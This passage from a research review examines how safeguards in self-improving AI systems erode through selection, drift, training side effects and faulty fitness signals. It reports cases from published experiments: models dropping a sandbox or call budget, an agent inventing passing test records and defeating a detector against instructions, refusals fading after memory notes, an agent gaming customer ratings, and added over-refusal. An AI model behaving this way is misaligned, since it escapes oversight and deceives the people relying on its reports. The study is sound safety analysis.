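(9/10) × (10/11) × … × (78/79) = 9/79

or about 11%. By the time the archive holds 800 agents, it is about 1%. The tenth agent's old skills and old safeguards are equally likely to come back this way. A revived agent also lacks whatever its successors learned, so its descendants have to gain those improvements again.

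The entry rule for the archive is less neutral, because Zhang and colleagues admitted an agent only if it ran and could still edit code. Every possible parent could therefore edit code, but the rule did not require any safeguard inside the agent. The researchers relied on protections outside the agent, including an isolated test environment and human oversight.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which Ren and colleagues describe in their survey. The algorithm undoes a system's changes to itself unless the long-term rate of reward has increased since the system made them. It can remove a useless skill, but it would also remove a safeguard that lowers the reward.

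### Why useless code accumulates

Genetic programming breeds computer programs by picking those that score well and altering them or swapping pieces between them. Researchers noticed in the early 1990s that the programs kept growing after their scores had stopped improving, and that much of the added code did nothing. They call this growth bloat and have offered several explanations for it.

One explanation is that useless code protects useful code from random changes. Suppose a program has 10 instructions that matter, and each copy has one randomly chosen instruction altered. If the program contains nothing else, every alteration hits one of those 10, but adding 90 useless instructions reduces the share that do to 10%. Padded programs therefore leave more working copies, even though the padding doesn't improve their own scores.

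William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in 1997 that programs can grow without any such advantage. For any score, there are many more long programs than short ones, so a search that accepts any equally good program will tend to find longer ones. Terence Soule and James Foster proposed in 1998 that harmless swaps also favour growth. A swap can remove only a small piece without damaging something useful, but the piece that replaces it can be any size. According to a later theory, swapping produces many tiny programs that can hardly solve anything, and when selection removes them, the average length rises.

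These explanations are compatible, and all involve selection for the score. If the algorithm picks parents at random and swaps pieces in the usual way, programs don't grow on average.

Bloat, the accumulation of useless code, is a counterexample to Lin and colleagues' statement that "evolution optimizes costs away". Useless code takes up memory and running time, but it builds up when the score ignores both. An agent's permission check could survive for the same reason. Engineers often limit bloat by subtracting points for length, which could cause the check to be removed. If every 100 lines of code lower the score by one point, deleting a 50-line check that no test task needs raises the score by half a point.

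A safeguard that remains in the code may also have stopped working, because an edit can break a check without changing the score if no test triggers it. A developer has to run a test that triggers the check to confirm that it still works, because finding it in the code is not enough.

### A limit that digital organisms evolved past

Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each mutant and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The replication rate stayed level at first but later began to rise again. His first revision of the limit also failed, but he eventually found one that worked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the case in a collection of unexpected results from such experiments.

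In this population, faster replication was still an advantage everywhere except in the test. The result fits the argument of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that imperfect control selects for escape. It is weak evidence of how often limits fail, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising. But they say the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

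### Forgetting in neural networks

Training a neural network on a new task adjusts its weights to reduce errors on the new examples. It doesn't account for old skills unless the developer adds something to protect them, so the network can lose them severely. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

How much a language model forgets depends heavily on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which here came from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, in percentage points of accuracy. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on tasks not included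 in the training, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A Qwen model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern, losing an average of 6 to 29 points after supervised fine-tuning and almost none after reinforcement learning. The tasks used to measure loss included two safety tests, so these averages combine lost capabilities with lost safeguards and can't show whether either eroded faster.

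Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself currently produces. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm caused about as little forgetting. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model also made little difference in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new examples at the start of each pass through the training data.

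Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. A new task often has many correct solutions, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to settle on one close to its existing behaviour. They measure closeness with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to one correct answer, 20% to another correct answer and 20% to wrong ones. Rewarding either correct answer can shift their probabilities to 75% and 25%. Training only on examples that use the second answer raises its probability to 100%. Both resulting models are always right, but the divergence Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the old probability of each answer and *q* the new one, is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second.

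In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total size of the weight changes explained only 34%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. When the researchers constructed training examples that kept the small network as close as possible to its original behaviour, supervised learning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data is valuable but report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

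Later work shows that on-policy data is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports little forgetting after training on a single coding benchmark. Its method gives a copy of the model extra information, such as feedback on an answer, and then uses the copy to teach the original word by word. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, applied the method to mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Accuracy in mathematics reached 56% after the first stage but ended at 34%. Tool use ended at 10%, down from 49% before training. One variant's accuracy fell almost to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning made smaller gains at first, reaching 45% in mathematics, but finished above the original model in every category.

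Wang and colleagues also found that skills moderately similar to the training task were most at risk, while very similar and very different skills mostly improved. An unused dangerous skill might therefore survive long training on unrelated tasks but weaken with training on moderately similar ones.

Reinforcement learning causes the least forgetting, but it has difficulty starting a skill from nothing. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) explains that the model must succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning has anything to reward, while supervised fine-tuning can teach a new skill but causes more forgetting. Reinforcement learning therefore has a low loss rate *l* for existing skills and a gain rate *g* near zero for skills the model never shows. A loop that uses supervised examples to acquire new skills and then reinforcement learning to improve them could have a high gain rate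 without losing much during the second stage.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody knows whether their result holds for the largest ones.

### Skills that are hidden but still present

A model that fails an old test may still hold the knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) examines sharp falls in performance within about 150 training steps, which seems too fast for the knowledge to have disappeared. The researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old material and tested it on the other half, where good answers had to come from knowledge it still held. The results supported the view that the knowledge had survived. The paper also covers safety training, so a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may sometimes need only brief retraining to refuse them again.

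Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe a network that partly recovered facts it had seemed to forget. They trained it on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, and then only on new people, whose details overlapped with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as this training continued, and then declined slowly. The network never saw group A again, so much of the information must have survived the collapse.

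They explain the collapse as a shift that all the stored facts share. Early training pushes the internal representation of every fact in the same direction, towards the kinds of answers the new facts need. This hides the facts in group A without much changing how they differ from one another. Once the network starts learning the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with this, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes that differ from fact to fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline. When the new biographies overlapped with both groups, the network forgot both slowly and steadily, with no collapse or recovery. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

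A test at the lowest point would have suggested that the facts in group A were lost, although the network would soon recall many of them without help. An evaluator who measures a dangerous capability only once can make the same mistake. The slow decline is closer to Muller's ratchet, because nothing in the new data repairs it.

### Removing a capability on purpose

Developers sometimes try to delete dangerous knowledge with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular content while leaving other abilities intact. The removed knowledge often comes back, which suggests that the forgetting is not thorough.

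*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that unlearned knowledge can return quickly during later training, even on unrelated data. According to *BLUR* (2025), people can accidentally undo unlearning by making ordinary changes to a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with an ideal in which developers retrain a model without the unwanted material. Harmless later training should not bring that material back in the retrained model, but it tends to do so after unlearning. A common explanation, which Samyak Jain and colleagues gave in 2023, is that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a capability and leaves most of it underneath.

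A self-improving system that keeps training its own weights could therefore regain a deleted capability without aiming to. This is evidence that deleted capabilities remain recoverable, not that they remain active.

Newer methods make unlearned knowledge harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier methods are weak because they mainly change the most prominent features of a model's internal representations, which later training easily restores. Its method targets less prominent features and was more durable. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports slower recovery than with older methods, though its method still falls short of full retraining.

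The best result comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), in which a model correctly answered only 3% of questions about the removed facts after further training on other material. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of the five removed topics and questioned it about the other three. Accuracy on those three rose from 5% to 15% with longer training. Unlearning can therefore last through some kinds of later training, but none of these tests followed a model through the many rounds of training that a self-improving system might undergo.

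### Capabilities that a model never gains

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed text on certain hazardous areas of biology. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in some versions a small language model then reviewed them. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Running the reviewing model took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

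The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, because later training has little to uncover when a model never had the capability. Safeguards added after the original training failed in less than a tenth as many steps.

Filtering only affects what the weights contain. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A self-improving agent might find such material and save it in notes that every successor can access, or add it to its training data. Filtering would therefore have to cover each new source of data, not just the founder's original training set.

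Filtering also works best when the dangerous knowledge is in documents the developer does not need. Skill at finding flaws in software is harder to exclude, because a model learns much of it from the same material it needs to learn to write and repair programs.

### What weights, tool libraries and archives keep by default

A trained network keeps everything it has learned as long as its weights don't change. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, all used language models with fixed weights, so no rewrite of an agent's code could erase what those models had learned. Once training resumes, skills need upkeep to stay usable. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, let the model learn from its own answers, or retest old skills and repair the losses. They will do this for skills they value, so a dangerous skill will be maintained mainly if it overlaps with a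 useful one. But a lack of upkeep does not reliably remove a dangerous skill, because it may still be recoverable from the weights. A successor trained from scratch starts with neither dangerous skills nor safeguards, and acquires each only if its training teaches it.

Tool libraries keep their contents by default, and a saved tool can outlast the model that wrote it. Zhang and colleagues found that improvements their agents had made to their own code still helped after the researchers switched to a different language model. But the agent's ability to find and choose the right tool needs upkeep. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to remove unproductive ones. Yu and colleagues observed that a library with a size limit also discards tools.

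The library preserves safety tools and dangerous tools equally well, but the agent may stop using the safety tools. An agent has a reason to call a tool that helps it finish a task, while it may have no reason to call one that checks whether the task is allowed, unless the surrounding code forces the call or the score rewards it.

Archives keep both capabilities and safeguards with the least upkeep, because adding a new version doesn't alter the old ones. But the archive must include everything a version needs to run. If an agent relies on a language model hosted by another company, and that company withdraws it, the saved code alone won't restore the agent's earlier performance. Removing a capability from an archive takes deliberate work. If a dangerous skill first appeared in the tenth of 80 versions, up to 71 versions may have it, and deleting only the current one leaves up to 70 that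 can still be used as parents of new versions.

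## How much safeguards cost, and when they pay

An archive or tool library stores safeguards as faithfully as dangerous skills. Selection will remove a safeguard and keep a dangerous skill only if the safeguard lowers the fitness signal. Researchers have measured the overhead of several safeguards, but mostly in quantities that a self-improving system's fitness signal may not include.

### Four kinds of cost

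A safeguard can lower a system's scores on ordinary tasks or make the system refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It can use extra computing and delay the answer, for example when a second model reads everything the first one writes. It can also take up human reviewers' time.

Lin and colleagues define a fitness signal broadly, as a numerical reward, a written critique, selection pressure or an outcome in the environment. Whether such a signal reflects a cost depends on what it measures.

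| Cost | Score on ordinary tasks | Score with a limit on time or computing | Continued use by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower task scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, if customers notice |
| Wrong refusals | Only if some tasks look dangerous | Only if some tasks look dangerous | Yes |
| Extra computing and delay | No | Yes | Through price and speed |
| Human review time | No | Only if the clock runs during review | Through price and speed |

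For selection among versions to remove a safeguard, the safeguard also has to put some versions at a disadvantage to others. If a person spends an hour reviewing every new version, each generation takes an hour longer, but no version gains an advantage over another. The whole lineage improves more slowly than that of a competitor who skips the review, so the pressure to drop the review falls on the developer.

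Review during an agent's own work can reduce the time it has for tasks. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and waits three minutes each time, it loses two hours that a version that never asks can spend on tasks. A score based on tasks completed per day would favour the version that never asks.

### The safety tax

The best-known measurements are of task scores. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering. All three had 32 billion weights and were built on the same Qwen model. The researchers trained each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One dataset, DirectRefusal, gave a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, a sample from an existing dataset called SafeChain, gave long reasoning before the answer.

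They then measured accuracy on mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 other harmful questions that got a harmful answer. The table shows the results for their main model, s1.1-32B.

| Version | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
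| After safety training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. On the other two models, it lowered accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 1 point on one of these models and by 8 points on the other. The model that lost 8 points became no safer, and its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

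AIME 2024, one of the three tests behind the averages, has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% after SafeChain training amounts to three problems. The drops of 7 points on GPQA and 4 points on the larger mathematics test are less likely to be due to chance.

The reasoning training caused the largest loss of safety in the table, raising the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. The refusals weakened as a by-product of that training, not because of their overhead, so reducing that overhead would not prevent this kind of loss.

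Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards.

### How far better training reduces the tax

Later work suggests that the training examples caused much of the loss in reasoning ability from safety training. A model that imitates another model's refusals also picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which can make its own reasoning worse. This fits the research on forgetting, in which models forgot less when they learned from their own answers.

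In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own safety examples. They told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that a separate filter classified as safe, and then trained the model to respond that way without the hint. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, harmful answers on one test fell from 38% to 10%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. When Qwen3-1.7B was instead trained on examples from a different model of similar size, its accuracy fell by 22.6 points.

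That improvement depended partly on how the researchers trained the model. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Fu, Yu and colleagues repeated the ThinkSafe method in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), but trained all the weights. All five of their models lost between 0.7 and 7.4 points of accuracy.

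Fu and colleagues then tried a method of their own. The model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of it that has received safety instructions supplies a correction for each token (a word or piece of a word). The two copies disagreed most in the first ten tokens, where an answer turns towards helping or refusing, so the corrections leave most of the later reasoning alone. The results for the three Qwen3 models were:

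| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 51.7% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 15.4% | 1.7% → 6.4% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 71.4% → 72.0% | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0.2% → 11.9% |
| 8 billion weights | 84.0% → 86.6% | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 6.2% |

Two models from another family lost 0.3 and 1.2 points of accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore became small or disappeared in all but the smallest model, but every model refused more harmless requests, which a developer who looked only at reasoning scores would miss.

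The largest model's gain came entirely from two coding tests, on which it improved by about 10 and 6 points. It did slightly worse on the three mathematics and science tests. A loop would therefore favour the safer version of this model if it scored coding, and the less safe version if it scored science questions.

Lee and colleagues also retested DirectRefusal, and the result was more extreme. Qwen3-8B's reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, but its refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 37.6%. A loop that measured only mathematics and science would keep this version, although many users would find it very frustrating.

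The apparent gain in reasoning may not be real, because the two groups got different scores for the same model before any safety training. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7% on GPQA in Lee and colleagues' tests and 58.8% in Fu and colleagues' tests. After DirectRefusal, it scored 59.4%. Differences in test procedure can evidently be as large as the loss in reasoning from safety training.

Other methods try to prevent the conflict directly. One approach, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead adjust each training step. They define the tax as

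tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

At each step, they calculate which change to the weights would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that would worsen reasoning. Suppose there are only two weights, and reasoning improves when the first one rises. If the safety change would lower the first weight by 1 and raise the second by 2, the corrected change leaves the first alone and still raises the second by 2.

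Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the tax in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. The mathematical guarantee covers only small steps and only the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Their definition counts a gain in reasoning as a tax of zero, so it can't show when a safeguard improves reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

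### The running cost of a deployed safeguard

Some safeguards check a model's conversations without changing its weights. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, are separate models trained to recognise and block conversations about making chemical, biological and similar weapons. Their main drawbacks are the extra computing they need and the harmless requests they wrongly refuse.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing that it might not have been practical. The next version increased the computing needed to run the protected model by 23.7%. The full *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) says this version used less computing than the prototype partly because its classifiers were built from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage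 points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that could have been due to chance.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing of the successor at about 1% and its refusals of harmless requests at 0.05%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how the computing cost fell. A cheap classifier screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a better, more expensive one. In one version, the cheap classifier used about a third as much computing as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of conversations. The total was therefore about

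1/3 + 1/10 = 43%

of the computing needed to run the expensive classifier on everything. The final version screens conversations with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the protected model produces anyway, and passes on about 5.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the old and new designs directly. The new design used 3.5% as much compute as the old, which is consistent with a fall from 23.7% to about 1%. Refusals in this comparison fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, a much smaller improvement than the earlier figure of 0.38% suggests.

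Neither refusal rate would change a typical benchmark score much. If 500 test tasks resembled ordinary conversations, a system with a wrongful refusal rate of 0.38% would have an 85% chance of refusing at least one, compared with 22% at a rate of 0.05%. Losing one task would change the score far less than the chance variation between two runs. A set of coding tasks might also contain nothing that looks dangerous, so the system would have little reason to refuse any.

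The overhead of these classifiers fell because Anthropic kept working on them after the prototype proved impractical. This resembles compensation in bacteria, but a loop that can delete a check is under no pressure to reduce the check's overhead instead.

### When safeguards pay

Evidence that alignment training can help performance is older than the safety tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the early studies. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues found that large models lost little capability when a prompt told them to behave well. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained models on human feedback. Models with fewer than about 10 billion weights lost capability, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion improved on tests without worked examples.

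Those results are old, and the models are small by current standards. The results also reflect the combined effect of training models to follow instructions and to avoid harm. This combined training can raise scores even if the refusals it teaches lower them, and a self-improving loop that can separate the two parts could keep the instruction-following and drop the harm avoidance.

Canale also measured how the work needed to make a model safe grows with its size. To hold successful attacks on a family of text classifiers below 10%, the computing needed for defensive training grew in proportion to

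(model size)^0.60

A model ten times larger needed about four times as much defensive training. If the developer's budget also grows tenfold, the share spent on defence falls by 60%. For language models with up to 72 billion weights, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. Both exponents rose towards 1 among the largest models, so the advantage of size may not continue. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the results were too uncertain to show whether size helped.

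Customers may also pay for some of the behaviour that safety training produces. OpenAI reported in 2022 that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The raters were not customers, but their choices show that how well a model follows instructions can matter more to people than its size. If customers have the same preference, a safeguard that keeps an agent within its instructions should help the agent survive.

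This incentive is strongest when the customer would suffer the harm. A company that uses a coding agent benefits from a check that stops the agent from deleting company files, but gains little from one that stops it from helping someone else build a weapon, even though that failure could be much worse. Customers can therefore favour some safeguards and be indifferent to others, or even dislike them.

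A safeguard can raise a task score for the same reason. For example, a permission check will raise the score of an agent that sometimes deletes files it needs to finish its work, provided the check prevents these deletions and they would otherwise happen often enough in the test.

### From a measured cost to a rate of loss

The odds formula for selection requires the number of successors left by versions with a safeguard for each successor left by versions without it. None of these studies measured successors, so using their figures means assuming that successors are proportional to the test score or to the number of runs that a fixed computing budget allows. For example, a version that needs 23.7% more computing per run gets 1/1.237, or 81%, as many runs.

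| Safeguard | Measured change | Successors relative to versions without it | Effect on a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain training of s1.1-32B | Accuracy 63.4% → 56.3% | 0.89 | Falls from 99% to 50% in about 39 generations |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% more computing | 0.81 | Falls from 99% to 50% in about 22 generations |
| Anthropic's classifiers, successor | About 1% more computing | 0.99 | Falls from 99% to 50% in about 462 generations |
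| Fu and colleagues' training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy 84.0% → 86.6% | 1.03 | Rises from 1% to 50% in about 154 generations |

The generation counts are illustrations, and a different selection rule would change them completely. If a loop compared two versions on 500 tasks and kept only the higher scorer, the safer version would lose about 99% of comparisons, assuming SafeChain's accuracy figures and independent results. The first proposal to remove the safeguard would therefore probably succeed. The 2025 classifiers would not affect selection if the loop ignored computing use. Nor would they affect it if the developer ran them on every version from outside the loop, since all versions would then have the same computing overhead.

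The figures show that a safeguard can lower a system's measured fitness, barely change it or raise it, depending on the safeguard and on what the loop measures. Lin and colleagues' statement that "safety is costly" is therefore true of some safeguards under some fitness signals, but it can't serve as a general premise for the claim that selection removes safeguards.

### The comparison that would settle it

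A direct test would start two groups of lineages from the same founder, one with a safeguard and one without. Everything else would stay the same, including the model, the tasks and the computing budget. The researchers would score both groups with the signal that determines which versions survive, and count each group's successors. They would need to test one safeguard at a time, because a check that uses few resources and one that uses many could otherwise hide each other's effects.

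Detecting a small loss of performance from a safeguard requires a large test. If pass rates are near 50% and the results are independent, researchers need about 39,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both versions attempt the same tasks and their results differ on only 5% of them, about 3,900 tasks are enough.

Measuring how safeguards affect repeated improvement requires a comparison group without them. In *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds while safeguards checked for rule violations and drift from the original goal. The quality of its code rose by 18.3%, so the safeguards did not prevent improvement. But this result comes from runs with the safeguards on, and the model might have improved more, or less, without them. The paper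 also gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the model's answers stabilized.

If systems with and without the safeguard left equally many successors in a direct test, selection would not be removing the safeguard. Any loss would have to come from drift or from an agent deliberately removing it, and making the safeguard less burdensome would do little to prevent either.

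## Experiments on safety across generations of self-improving AI

Six studies published between 2023 and October 2026 examine how safety changes when AI systems repeatedly modify themselves. None compares matched lineages with and without a safeguard, so readers have to infer the cause of each decline in safety from the experiment's design.

A decline in safety can have four causes, and each calls for a different remedy. The loop may select against a safeguard that lowers performance, or the safeguard may disappear through random drift. Training, or notes that an agent collects for another purpose, may weaken it as a side effect. The fitness signal may also be faulty, so that a version can score well without the quality the designers meant to measure.

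### A program that rewrites itself

The earliest of these experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models now long out of date. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, called an improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code, tests them and returns the highest-scoring one. They then had the improver work repeatedly on its own code, while the language model stayed the same. With GPT-4, average performance on the test task rose over three rounds, but with GPT-3.5 it fell.

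In a safety test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each wrote 10,000 separate improvements of the original improver. The improver's code ran untested programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. GPT-4 left out the sandbox in 42 of its versions, and GPT-3.5 in 12. With a written warning in the code, the counts were 46 and 17, but those increases could be due to chance. Where the models commented on removing the sandbox, they cited efficiency or a similar reason.

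All these versions started from the same program and none had descendants, so the counts measure how often a model proposes dropping the sandbox, but not how often a loop would keep such a proposal. If a loop using GPT-4 kept every such proposal, a lineage would have a 19% chance of losing the sandbox within 50 generations, and half of all lineages would have lost it after about 165. If the loop kept only one in ten, half would have lost it after about 1,650 generations.

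The same project provides the clearest case in the six studies of selection against a constraint that lowers performance. The improver had a fixed budget of calls to the language model and the scoring function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the budget, most of the early programs kept to it anyway, but programs that ignored it performed better, so the improver selected them. Obeying the limit meant fewer attempts and therefore a lower score, which is the mechanism Lin and colleagues describe. However, Zelikman and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened or how large the advantage was, and a call budget is only a mild example of a safeguard.

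The budget limits also disappeared because the model often left them out when it rewrote the improver, which it described as a "simplification". Nothing suggests that those versions won because they lacked the limits, so this loss looks like drift. Two processes therefore removed the same limits, and someone who saw only the final program could not tell which was responsible. Zelikman and colleagues responded by moving the limits out of the code under revision and into the task description.

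### A perfect score for the wrong agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves. The language model in these agents sometimes wrote what looked like the record of a software test, with passing results, when it had run no test. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system could evolve agents without this fault, a goal close to honesty. On each of three tasks, an agent earned up to 1 point if its record contained no invented results, and up to 2 if it also used real tools throughout.

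Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 by making real progress, for example by removing invented results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it did so by defeating the detector, against an explicit instruction, without fixing the underlying fault.

The cause here was a faulty measure. Lin and colleagues expect safeguards to erode when the fitness signal leaves out safety. In this run the signal measured something very like safety, but the highest scorer still lacked the quality that Zhang and colleagues wanted. A loop that kept only its best-scoring version would have discarded the better agent. The archive kept both, although its rule for picking parents favours high scores, which gives the false solution an advantage.

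Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They report that agents gamed the measure more often when the code was visible, but not how much more often. Hiding the code evidently reduces gaming but doesn't prevent it, since the agent with the perfect score arose while the code was hidden. One run on three tasks can't establish how common such agents are.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their main coding experiments. They monitored the agents' scores and code changes, but the coding benchmarks used to score the agents did not test whether an agent would refuse a harmful request. Later experiments showed that an agent's refusals can weaken even when its language model stays fixed.

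### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined all the places where an agent can store its changes. They treated its tools, memory and workflow (the sequence of steps in which it calls the model) as separate categories.

To study the effects of changing a model's weights, researchers tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they had generated, mostly in programming and planning. Every model gave fewer safe responses after this training. When the researchers repeated the training on two models with 7 billion weights each and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

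Shao and colleagues say that safety fell even when the training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. This is a side effect of training, much like the loss of refusals that Huang and colleagues saw when they trained a model to reason. Part of the decline took place in base models, which had few safeguards to lose because they had not yet been trained to refuse. A short course of safety training slightly raised one model's rate of safe answers, from 59.5% to 62.75%, but this was still below its original rate.

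The largest fall came from memory alone. Shao and colleagues used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, and gave it three rounds of practice at repairing software. The agent distilled its experience into notes on strategy. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with these results:

| Condition | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
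| No notes | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its notes | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With its notes, and told to treat them only as reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The weights had not changed, so deleting the notes should restore the refusals. In the terms used for capabilities, this safeguard was inactive but recoverable. The refusals weakened as a side effect of learning something else, but the experiment compares an agent that has notes only with one that has none, so it is unclear whether these particular strategies were responsible or whether any long text about programming would have had the same effect.

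A simulated customer-service agent changed much more abruptly. It remembered its past conversations and the ratings customers gave it. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as a way to get good ratings. The cause is again a faulty measure, because a customer's rating does not reflect the interests of the company that pays the refund. The researchers used only 10 test questions at each stage, so a single changed answer would move the result by 10 percentage points.

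They also tested seven leading models on 40 cases with invented histories of this kind. The models never chose an unsafe action without a history, but with one, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose unsafe actions in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent whose soothing answers had earned good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the result shows how much harm a misleading history can do, but it is little evidence of how often agents would accumulate one.

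The tests of tools show how easily an agent can add a danger, but they can't show a decline because they have no earlier version for comparison. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely when an agent made a tool for one task and reused it in a more sensitive one. When Shao and colleagues offered agents popular software projects with malicious code hidden inside, the most cautious of six models rejected only 7.28% of them. The same model rejected 69.0% when told to assess each project's safety first, so it could detect most of the dangers but seldom checked for them unprompted.

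Only the workflow experiment involved selecting among versions. An automated search tried different workflows for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the one that scored best on ordinary programming exercises. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

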